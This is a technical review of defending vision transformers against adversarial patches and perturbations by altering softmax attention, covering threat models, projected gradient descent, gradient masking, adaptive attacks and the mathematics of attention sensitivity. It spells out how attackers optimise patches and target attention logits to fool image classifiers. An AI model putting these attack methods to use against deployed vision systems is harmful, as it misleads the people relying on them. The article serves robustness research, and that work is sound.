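# Changing softmax attention to defend transformers against adversarial inputs: temperature, token diversity, pooling and randomisation

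## How softmax attention works and how attacks on it are measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a set of tokens. Each token is a vector that represents a small piece of the input, such as part of a word or a square of pixels. The network's layers update every token by mixing in information from the others, and attention determines how much each one contributes. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same network to images. Most of the evidence about defending attention comes from vision transformers of this type.

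An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. Attention weights depend on the input, so an attacker who controls a single token can try to raise that token's weight until the other tokens have little effect. Several proposed defences change the attention step to make this harder.

### One image through a vision transformer

A vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches cuts a 224×224-pixel colour photograph into 196 patches (14 rows of 14). Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colour channels), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of the model's working width, which is also 768 in the ViT-Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The model puts a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture, at the front of the sequence. Each of the 197 tokens then receives a learned position embedding that marks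 its place.

ViT-Base has 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing vector. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for each class from the class token alone. Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks, so all the image information the classifier uses has to reach the class token through them.

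Inside an attention block, three learned linear maps produce three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. (ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own maps and with vectors 64 numbers long.) To update token *i*, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j*, itself included, and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is the attention logit, a similarity score that can be any number. A softmax then turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values in those proportions:

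$$z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(z_{im}/T)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The attention output for all tokens is softmax(QKᵀ / (T√d_k))V, where T is the attention temperature. Setting T to 1 gives the standard formula. Attention temperature differs from the better-known temperature on a model's final output, which rescales the class scores or next-word probabilities after attention has been computed.

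The division by √d_k works as a fixed temperature. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so a larger d_k tends to produce larger logits. They suspect that large logits push the softmax into regions where its gradients nearly vanish, which slows training.

Because the softmax exponentiates, moderate differences in logits become extreme differences in weight. Suppose 196 of the 197 tokens have a logit of 0. If the remaining token has a logit of 5, it gets 43% of the weight, and if it has a logit of 10, it gets 99%. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 halves the logit of 10 to 5, which brings the weight back down to 43%. An attacker then needs a larger logit to make one token dominate, but one who can drive it up to 20 gets the 99% again.

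Attention entropy, −Σ α log α over one query's weights, measures how evenly those weights are spread across tokens. It is 0 if one token gets all the weight and about 5.3 (the natural logarithm of 197) if all 197 tokens get equal weight. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, described a pattern they named token overfocusing, in which nearly all queries put most of their weight on the same few tokens. They plotted the weights among the 196 patches as a matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each token it attends to, and the pattern appeared as a few strong vertical lines. Low entropy alone does not imply overfocusing, since each query could concentrate on a different token.

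Language models that write text from left to right use the same formula, but for each query they set the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity. A token can therefore receive attention weight only from queries at its own position or after it.

### The idea under test

If no single token can dominate the weighted sum, an attacker who controls one token can do less. In the first layer this has a simple exact form. Say the attacker has rewritten patch *k*. The queries, keys and values of the other tokens are as they were, so the weights on those tokens keep their proportions to one another and merely shrink to make room. For any other token *i* the output is then

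$$o_i=(1-\alpha_{ik})\,m_i+\alpha_{ik}\,v_k$$

where m_i is the weighted mean of the values of the untouched tokens. The attacker moves the output along the line from m_i towards v_k, and the attention weight fixes how far. At a weight of 5% the output travels 5% of the way.

The argument has gaps. Limiting the weight does not limit v_k, which the attacker also influences. From the second layer on, every token is slightly affected by the attack, so the premise of one bad token among many good ones no longer strictly holds. Flatter attention may also make the model less robust to noisy or blurred patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that vision transformers cope well with such patches because attention gives them little weight. A defence that evens out the weights gives them more.

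Researchers have tried four families of change:

- Temperature: divide the logits by a T other than 1, as Gu and colleagues did with a T above 1 under the name Smoothed Attention.
- Diversity and pooling: train different queries to draw on different tokens, or average each token with its neighbours before attention; Guo and colleagues did both.
- Capping: put a ceiling on the weight a token can receive, or replace the weighted mean with an average that outliers move less.
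- Randomisation: add noise to the attention step at run time, so that the attacker cannot know the exact weights in advance.

### Three kinds of disturbance

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities matter most for attention defences, because the three common perturbations affect the tokens in quite different ways.

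An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker can set freely. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical version, in which the patch has a fixed position and doesn't have to be inconspicuous. A patch the size of one token covers about 0.5% of the image. When Gu and colleagues attacked DeiT-small, a compact vision transformer, with a patch of this size, they turned 61.5% of correct predictions wrong if the patch was aligned with the token grid, but only 47.9% if it was placed at random, where it could cover parts of several tokens.

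A bounded perturbation changes every pixel, each by at most a small amount ε. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives 0.031 as a typical limit on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 levels out of 256. At that limit, the altered image looks the same as the original. All 196 patch tokens are slightly wrong and none has to stand out, so the argument about one dominant token is much weaker for these attacks.

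Natural corruption is image damage that no attacker chose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the usual test for it, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over the corruptions and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst change within a budget, so a model can have very good corruption robustness and still have zero adversarial robustness.

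A model that withstands one of these disturbances will not necessarily withstand another. Gu and colleagues compared DeiT-small, a transformer, with ResNet50, a convolutional network (the older type of image model, which slides small filters across the picture), after training both in the same way to similar clean accuracy. With natural corruption on all 196 patches, DeiT-small lost 38.9% of its correct predictions and ResNet50 lost 49.8%. A single adversarial patch reversed the order, with DeiT-small losing 61.5% and ResNet50 losing 30.6%. Carlini and colleagues warn that resisting bounded perturbations does not imply resisting more realistic attacks, although they think a model that fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against the more realistic attacks too.

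### How an attacker finds the input

Most tests give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers at run time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Many real attackers know less, but Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a designer should never rely on the method staying secret.

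With that access, the standard attack is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the loss, a number that grows as the correct class receives less probability.
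3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each pixel under the attacker's control, which gives the direction in which changing that pixel raises the loss.
4. Move each of those pixels a small fixed step in that direction.
5. Pull any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with step size η and Π for the pulling back, the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

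For a bounded perturbation, Π keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. For a patch, Π only keeps the patch's pixel values between black and white, and the rest of the image stays fixed. Gu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per patch, though successful attacks on DeiT-small needed 294 on average.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their models classified small images, however, and attention can make gradient attacks less reliable. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the gradients inside trained vision transformers and found that those through the attention weights were typically about 20 times smaller than those through the values, because the softmax is often saturated. Projected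 gradient descent with the ordinary loss therefore works mostly on the values, so an attention defence can withstand it without being tested on the weakness it is supposed to repair.

Adversarial training uses the same attack to build a defence. At each training step the attack produces altered versions of the images, and the model learns to classify those:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

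Here θ stands for the model's weights and S for the allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same model the following year and measured 47% accuracy.

### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify, so lower is better. If clean accuracy and the fooling rate refer to the same images, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the fooling rate. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and a 60% fooling rate has 32% robust accuracy. This conversion is only approximate for Gu and colleagues'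 figures, because they counted only images that both models being compared had classified correctly.

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the worst allowed attack, since a better attack could lower it. Lovisotto and colleagues used a loss aimed at the attention logits to reduce some vision transformers to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with a patch covering 0.5% of the image. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the inputs for which a proof shows that no allowed attack can change the correct answer.

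Robustness to natural corruption is usually measured by mean corruption error. For each of 15 corruption types, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The score is the average of the 15 ratios, times 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Guo and colleagues lowered one vision transformer's score from 46.1 to 43.7 while its clean accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.3%. The 2.4-point drop is relative to AlexNet's errors and is not a 2.4-point gain in accuracy. A model can also lower its score just by becoming more accurate overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a second version that subtracts the clean error before dividing. ResNets did somewhat worse than AlexNet on that version.

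### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Robust accuracy can be high because the model makes few errors or because the attack failed to find them. Gradient masking produces the second result by hiding useful gradients from the attack while leaving the errors in place. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Randomised defences are prone to gradient masking because the gradient from a single random draw points in a partly random direction. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step.

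Changes to the softmax can unintentionally have a similar effect, because sharper attention saturates more and a saturated softmax passes on very little gradient. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one. The absence of these signs does not prove that gradients are not obfuscated, though researchers proposing later defences began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample from work on defences that inject random noise.

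A better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. But evaluations described as adaptive can still overstate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been through an adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what was claimed. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, mostly ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss, but no single attack worked on all thirteen.

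## Checking whether attention is the weak point

Changing the attention step only helps if the attack works through attention. An adversarial patch can also fool a transformer because of the values it passes to other tokens, the way the model cuts the image into squares, or a training method that left the model fragile. Researchers have used several checks to tell these causes apart, mostly on image classifiers between 2021 and 2023.

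### A matched comparison

The simplest check is to run the same attack on a model without attention. Both models need the same training, because training choices alone can change the result a great deal. Gu and colleagues showed this with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With weight standardisation, which rescales the network's filters, one adversarial patch had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the activations in groups of channels, raised the rate to 71.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed (93.6% and 93.8%).

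For the main comparison, they therefore used the DeiT recipe to train two pairs of models, each roughly matched in size. The larger pair was DeiT-small (22 million parameters, 79.9% clean accuracy) and ResNet50 (25 million, 78.8%), and the smaller was DeiT-tiny and ResNet18. They then varied the number of patches they altered. For natural corruption, they applied 15 kinds of damage at the highest severity to randomly chosen patches.

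| Altered patches (of 196) | DeiT-small fooling rate | ResNet50 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 160, natural corruption | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 3, adversarial | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

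DeiT-small does better than ResNet50 on every row of natural corruption but worse on every row of adversarial patches. The smaller pair shows the same pattern, and one adversarial patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 63.3% of images and ResNet18 on 39.4%. DeiT-small is also more vulnerable when the attacker has to produce one particular wrong class, which worked on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50.

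But the gap depends on the threat model. When Gu and colleagues limited each pixel of the patch to a change of about 8 brightness levels, a single token-sized patch fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet50 on 2.9%. Under the same limit, a 112×112-pixel patch fooled them on 100% and 98.3%. For somebody defending against bounded perturbations of the whole image, this comparison gives no reason to single out attention.

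Patch position matters too. Gu and colleagues attacked each position on the grid separately. On ResNet18 the fooling rate ranged from 17% in one corner to 60% near the centre, while on DeiT-tiny it stayed between about 45% and 75% with no clear centre. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the ResNet test on images with the subject in a corner. The centre was still the most vulnerable position, which suggests that the network causes the pattern rather than the photographs. Lovisotto and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary gradient attacks. ResNet50 kept 49.0% robust accuracy with the patch in the corner and 31.1% with it in the centre, whereas ViT-B kept 3.1% and 2.4%. A test that only uses corner patches will therefore exaggerate the transformer's disadvantage.

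### Where the patch draws attention

A matched comparison shows that the transformer is weaker, but not why. Gu and colleagues looked inside the models in two ways.

One was a gradient map, which works on both kinds of model. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel and summed its absolute values over the three colour channels. For the correct class, the adversarial patch held 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet50. A token-sized patch covers 0.51% of the image, so the patch's share of the gradient was about four times its share of the area on the transformer and slightly less than its share of the area on the convolutional network. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the patch 8.3% of the time on DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time on ResNet50.

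This is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem. In more than nine cases out of ten, the largest gradient on DeiT-small was outside the patch, and Gu and colleagues describe the model's main attention as still on the object, with part of it drawn to the patch. Yet they derive their defence by assuming that the attacked patch gets an attention weight close to 1. Both can be true, because a gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the softmax has saturated, a token can have nearly all the weight and still show a small gradient, so a gradient map cannot establish how much weight the patch has.

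The other tool was attention rollout, which uses the attention weights directly. It averages each layer's weights over the heads, adds a term for the part of each token that skips the attention block, and multiplies the layers' matrices together to estimate how much each input patch contributes to the class token. In the example images, rollout attention increased on adversarial patches. It decreased on naturally corrupted patches when they covered the object, which fits the lower fooling rates in the table.

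Rollout leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks, so a token with a large weight and a negligible value still looks important. It also doesn't apply to a ResNet, for which Gu and colleagues had to average feature maps instead. With white-box access, one can more directly record the weight that the class token and the other queries give the patch, in each layer and head, on the clean image and on the attacked one. If those weights hardly change, a defence that limits them has little to correct.

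### Shifting the patch

An attack that exploits the token grid should stop working when the patch no longer lines up with the grid. Gu and colleagues optimised a patch at one position, then moved it without re-optimising it. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate was 0.3% after a shift of one pixel, 8.4% after 16 pixels (exactly one token) and 4.3% after 32 pixels. The rates on DeiT-tiny were much higher, at 2.5%, 29.2% and 18.2%. On the two ResNets, the rate was at most 0.7% after any shift.

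So the patch keeps some effect after each whole-token shift that Gu and colleagues tried, and loses nearly all of it after other shifts. They call the shifted patches highly effective, which is fair for DeiT-tiny but less so for DeiT-small, where the rate fell from 61.5% to 8.4%. Larger patches kept more of their effect. With a patch of 112×112 pixels, the rate after a one-token shift was 34.5% on DeiT-small and 54% on DeiT-tiny.

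They explain the pattern by attention, which an aligned patch can still mislead. But alignment would matter even if attention played no part. The model uses the same linear map to turn each patch into a vector, so a patch that moves by a whole token produces the same vector as before, apart from the position embedding. The move preserves its value vector just as well as its key. The lower fooling rate that they measured with randomly placed patches would also be expected if attention played no part. Both tests show that the attack depends on how the model divides the image into tokens, but don't separate the effect of the attention weights from everything else that happens to a token.

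### Taking attention away

If softmax attention causes the weakness, a model that processes the same tokens without it should be harder to fool. MLP-Mixer is close to such a model. It cuts the image into patches as a vision transformer does, but mixes them with a small feed-forward network whose weights stay fixed after training, so an attacker cannot raise a token's weight by changing a similarity score. Gu and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 31.4% on the base-sized Mixer, about half that of DeiT-small and almost the same as that of ResNet50. They took this to confirm that self-attention causes the vulnerability.

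In their tests, the Swin transformer was as robust as the convolutional networks even though it uses softmax attention, so softmax attention alone isn't enough to make a model fragile. Swin computes attention only among tokens in the same local window, and it shifts the windows from layer to layer. LeViT, a hybrid that puts convolutional layers before its attention blocks, fell between the two groups in robustness. Gu and colleagues conjecture that a single patch cannot manipulate Swin because the patch competes for attention only within a region and has different neighbours in different layers.

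Several other differences could produce the same ranking:

- Token size. Swin starts from 4×4-pixel patches and merges them later, so a 16×16 adversarial patch covers 16 of its first tokens. DeiT receives it as one.
- Read-out. DeiT classifies from the class token alone, whereas Swin and Mixer average over all the tokens at the end. Averaging dilutes one bad token whatever the attention weights were.
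- Model size. Mixer-base has about 59 million parameters, nearly three times as many as DeiT-small. Size may matter: under an ordinary gradient attack, Lovisotto and colleagues measured 1.5% robust accuracy for DeiT-tiny and 16.8% for DeiT-base.

Changing only one of these at a time would make the causal claim much stronger. For example, testing a DeiT that averages its tokens instead of using a class token would show how much of Mixer's advantage comes from the read-out.

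*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) provides a second comparison that includes Mixer. Its attack changes only the patches with the largest loss gradients, in at most 100 steps. The researchers tested ready-made models on 300 ImageNet images and did not match how the models were trained. The table gives robust accuracy, so higher is better.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One token, no pixel limit | Five tokens, one brightness level | 256 scattered pixels |
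|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 88.7% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| DeiT | 85.7% | 17.3% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.8% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 19.9% | 31.2% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 23.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0% | 26.6% | 11.6% | 1.3% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to token attacks than convolutional networks, by up to about 30 points. That figure comes from the comparison with ResNet-101. DeiT and ResNet-50 differ by 2.6 points under one free token, or about 8 images out of 300, which is within sampling error. The two ResNets differ by 30 points, so the choice of convolutional network matters as much as the choice between transformers and convolutional networks, a problem that matched training is meant to solve.

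The Mixer row is more informative. When the attacker can change one token without restriction, Mixer keeps nearly 10 points more accuracy than DeiT, in line with what Gu and colleagues found. When the attacker gets five tokens but can change each pixel by only one brightness level, the advantage disappears and both models fall to about 6%, well below ResNet-50. Mixer has no attention weights to capture, so its weakness here must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the patches it shares with DeiT. In the last column, the attacker can change as many pixels as a single token contains, anywhere in the image. DeiT's robust accuracy then drops from 17.3% to 4.7%, so an attacker doesn't need one dominant token to break this model.

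Joshi and colleagues also varied the patch size while keeping the number of patches allowed at five. With 4×4-pixel patches, DeiT kept 68.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 40.5%. With 8×8 patches, ResNet-50 was ahead, at 12.0% to DeiT's 8.3%, and with 16×16 patches, the size of a full token, both were close to zero. The transformer tolerates damage to a small part of a token better than ResNet-50 does, but loses that advantage as the damage covers more of the token.

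### When one key can capture every query

Lovisotto and colleagues first used artificial data to study which properties of an attention head let one key attract nearly all the queries. They drew random token vectors with mean μ and variance 1 in every coordinate, and set the query map to −w times the identity and the key map to +w times the identity, so that w controls the scale of both. The attacker may change only the first token, by at most ε per coordinate. The attack succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more.

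The smallest ε that succeeds becomes smaller under three conditions: a larger weight scale w, a higher dimension d_k, and inputs whose mean is further from zero. A short calculation shows why. If the attacker subtracts ε from every coordinate of the first token, query *i*'s logit for that token changes by

$$\Delta z_i = w^2\,\varepsilon\,\big(\mu\sqrt{d_k}+\xi_i\big)$$

where ξ_i is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs from query to query. When μ√d_k is well above 1, the bracket is positive for nearly every query, and one change to the key raises its logit for all of them together. When μ is 0, the same change raises the logit for about half the queries and lowers it for the rest. The factor w² then amplifies whatever happens.

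Lovisotto and colleagues describe the effect of μ geometrically. Uncentred inputs push the queries into one cluster and the keys into another. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so the attacker can move one key towards all of them. If queries and keys are mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries moves it away from others.

They then checked whether trained models meet the three conditions. The dimension is large by design. The inputs to attention are usually uncentred, because the normalisation layer before it adds a learned shift, and separate biases for queries and keys have a similar effect. For the weight scale, they measured the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is the most this product can stretch a token vector. In a base-sized vision transformer with random weights, it was about 0.8 in each of the first five layers. After training,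 it was 61.0 in the first layer of ViT-B, falling to 4.8 by the sixth, and 175.3 in the first layer of DeiT-B, falling to 28.7. A small change in one token can therefore change the logits far more after training.

These quantities help locate heads that an attacker could exploit, but they can't be used to rank models by robustness. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers, yet its robust accuracy under the same ordinary gradient attack is 16.8%, compared with 3.1% for ViT-B. The largest singular value describes a single direction, and changing the pixels in one patch may not be able to push the token that way. It also ignores the length of the vectors that enter the layer. The artificial attacker also has an easier task than a real one, because it edits the token vector directly and only has to capture attention, not change a prediction.

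Anyone repeating this check should compute each head's singular value and the distance between its average query and average key, relative to their spread. Heads that score high on both are the ones to watch when recording attention on attacked images. Attacking the attention logits directly gives stronger evidence. Lovisotto and colleagues disabled an object detector with patches optimised only to misdirect attention in one layer.

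### Token overfocusing

In the artificial setting an attacker creates the concentration, but Guo and colleagues found that trained vision transformers concentrate their attention even when the images are clean. In FAN, a transformer designed for robustness to corruption, they saw token overfocusing mainly in the middle and deep layers, while it was mild in the first 30% of layers. They also saw it in DeiT, in RVT (another robust design), and in models that label every pixel of a street scene.

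In FAN's last layer, the same few tokens were the most important in almost every head, so having several heads offered little protection. If the heads had relied on different tokens, losing one token would have harmed only some of them. The average cosine similarity between the attention maps of two heads was 0.63, where 1 means that the maps are proportional.

The favoured tokens were also unstable. When Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an image, the set of important tokens could change entirely. Across all of ImageNet, the similarity between the clean and noisy attention maps was very low. Researchers can test another model for this by running each image with and without noise and computing the cosine similarity of the two attention maps in every layer.

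This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that attention helps by moving away from damaged patches, but the experiments differ. Gu and colleagues usually corrupted only some of the patches, so attention could shift to clean ones, while Guo and colleagues added noise to the whole image. A shift in attention can therefore be useful or harmful, and low similarity between two attention maps does not by itself show that the model is failing. Guo and colleagues tested natural corruptions and other naturally occurring shifts in the data but didn't run an attack, so their observation doesn't show that an overfocused model is easier to fool with a patch.

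### Does concentration cause the fragility?

Concentrated attention and fragility often occur together. Spreading attention out works as a defence only if the concentration causes the fragility, and the more recent evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared attention entropy before and after making a model more robust. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three severities. Despite the paper's title, these corruptions were not adversarial. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the copy trained on the heaviest blur. Training on one type of corruption hardly helped with the other.

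They then averaged the entropy over all heads and queries in each layer and took the difference between an image and its corrupted version. For blur, the difference was largest in the original model, so fine-tuning seems to have made attention entropy less sensitive to blur. For noise, the original model's difference was noticeably larger only around layers 2 to 5, and the gap shrank in later layers, even though fine-tuning had also improved accuracy on noisy images. A model can apparently become more robust to noise without much change in how widely it spreads its attention in those later layers.

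The direction of the effect is unclear. Gao and colleagues interpret a negative difference in the early layers as a sign that attention on the corrupted image is more concentrated, but later interpret a positive difference the same way. The two readings cannot both be right. The entropy figures are also not enough on their own to show overfocusing.

*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on finding anomalies in images, reports a result that favours spreading attention. It sorts brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attends to in the last layer of a ViT-base model. Under a projected gradient descent attack, the groups with more widely spread attention lost less accuracy in locating the anomaly. However, this compares different images, not different versions of the model. Scans with widely spread attention may also differ in other ways, such as tumour size, that could explain the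 result.

*PatchGuard* also gives a theoretical argument that attention is easier to attack when each token attends only to itself. But when Guo and colleagues trained a model so that different queries used different tokens, each token put much of its attention weight on itself, and the attention maps became more stable under noise. Noise and an optimised attack are different tests, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that the number of tokens a query uses may matter less than whether all queries depend on the same ones.

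The relationship between attention entropy and robustness may also depend on the attention function. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) examines both in variants of ViT-B/16 that replace the softmax with simpler functions, and its results vary with the replacement. However, these results concern attribution maps, which show the pixels that mattered for a prediction, and a robust map does not guarantee a robust prediction.

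An intervention that changed only the concentration of attention would settle whether attention is the weak point. Gu and colleagues' Smoothed Attention comes close, because it changes only the temperature, and it lowered the fooling rate on DeiT. But a flatter softmax also changes the gradients that the attack relies on, so the lower fooling rate could partly reflect a weaker attack.

A designer can test the two routes separately before building a defence. The designer first records the attention weights on the clean image, then runs the attacked image through the model with those weights fixed in every layer, so that the patch can act only through the values and the feed-forward networks. If the correct prediction returns, the original attack needed to change the attention weights. The designer then optimises a new patch against the model with the attention weights still fixed. If the new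 patch fools the model almost as often as the old one did, preventing the attacker from redirecting attention is unlikely to be enough, because no realistic defence will hold the weights this steady.

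## What the mathematics says about focused attention and sensitivity

Concentrated attention can make a model more sensitive to an altered token or less sensitive, depending on how the alteration reaches the output. If the input changes slightly, output *i* of an attention head changes by

$$\delta o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\delta v_j+\sum_j \delta\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum is the value route, where changed values pass through unchanged weights. The second is the weight route, where weight shifts from some values to others. The test just described holds the attention weights fixed, which removes the second sum.

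### The value route

Collect the attention weights in a matrix P, with a row for each query and a column for each token that receives attention. The most that P can amplify a change in the values is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Two facts limit it:

- Every row of P sums to 1. If all the values change by the same amount, every output changes by that amount too, so the spectral norm is at least 1.
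- The square of the spectral norm is at most the largest row sum times the largest column sum. The row sums are 1, so the norm is at most the square root of the largest column sum, which is the total weight that one token receives from all the queries.

If attention is uniform, each of the N queries gives every token a weight of 1/N. Every column of the attention matrix then sums to 1, and the matrix's spectral norm is 1. The norm is also 1 if each query puts all its weight on a different token. But if all N queries put all their weight on the same token, changing that token's value by δ changes all N outputs by δ, and the combined length of those changes is √N times the length of δ. The spectral norm is then √N, or 14 for an image of 196 patches. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range, from 1 to √N.

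Sharp attention therefore causes harm through this mechanism only when different queries focus on the same tokens, as in token overfocusing.

The spectral norm measures the worst-case amplification when the attacker can alter every token. If only token *k* changes, the amplification is the length of column *k* of the attention matrix, √(Σᵢ α²ᵢₖ). With 196 tokens, this equals 1/14 for uniform attention, 1 if each query attends only to a different token, and 14 if every query attends only to token *k*. So uniform and fully diverse attention have the same spectral norm, but uniform attention shrinks a change to a single token 14 times more.

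These figures measure the change across all outputs. DeiT classifies from the class token alone, so in its last layer only one row of P matters, and a change to any value is multiplied by at most 1. The factor of 14 applies in earlier layers, where a captured head copies the patch's value into every token.

### The weight route

The weight route depends on how strongly the softmax reacts to a change in the logits. Write p for one row of P and z for its logits. The Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, is

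$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)$$

Raising one token's logit slightly raises its own weight at the rate p(1 − p)/T and takes that weight from the other tokens in proportion to what they have. At T = 1, three rows show the range:

- In a one-hot row, where one token has all the weight, every entry of the matrix is 0. A small change in the logits has no effect.
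- In a uniform row, the matrix divides any change that sums to zero by N, and ignores a shift common to all the logits. Its norm is 1/N, or about 0.005 for 196 tokens.
- In a row split equally between two tokens, the matrix has 1/4 on the diagonal for those two and −1/4 off it. Its norm is 1/2.

No row has a norm above 1/2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work gave the limit as 1. For rows in between, Yudin and colleagues prove that the norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. On ImageNet images in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this bound was within about 3.5% of the exact norm on average.

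The table puts the two routes together for 196 tokens at T = 1.

| Attention pattern | Spectral norm of P | Amplification of one favoured token's value | Norm of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Each query on a different token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All queries on the same token | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| All queries split between the same two tokens | 9.9 | 7 | 0.5 |

A moderate increase in temperature can make a focused row more sensitive to small changes, even though it makes the row harder to capture completely. The increase shrinks the factor 1/T in the Jacobian, but it also changes p. In the earlier example of one token with a logit of 10 and 196 with a logit of 0, raising T from 1 to 2 cuts the leading token's weight from 99% to 43% and raises the Jacobian's norm from about 0.009 to about 0.12. At T = 10, the row is nearly uniform and the norm is only 0.001.

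### Flat rows can still flip

A Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a query attends to two tokens, and the clean one has a logit 10 higher than the attacker's. The attacker's token has a weight of 0.005%, and raising its logit by 1 increases that to only 0.012%. Raising it by 10 makes the weights equal, and raising it by 20 gives the attacker's token 99.995%. The weight changes quickly when the logits are close and very little when they are far apart, so the derivative on the clean image would show almost no sensitivity.

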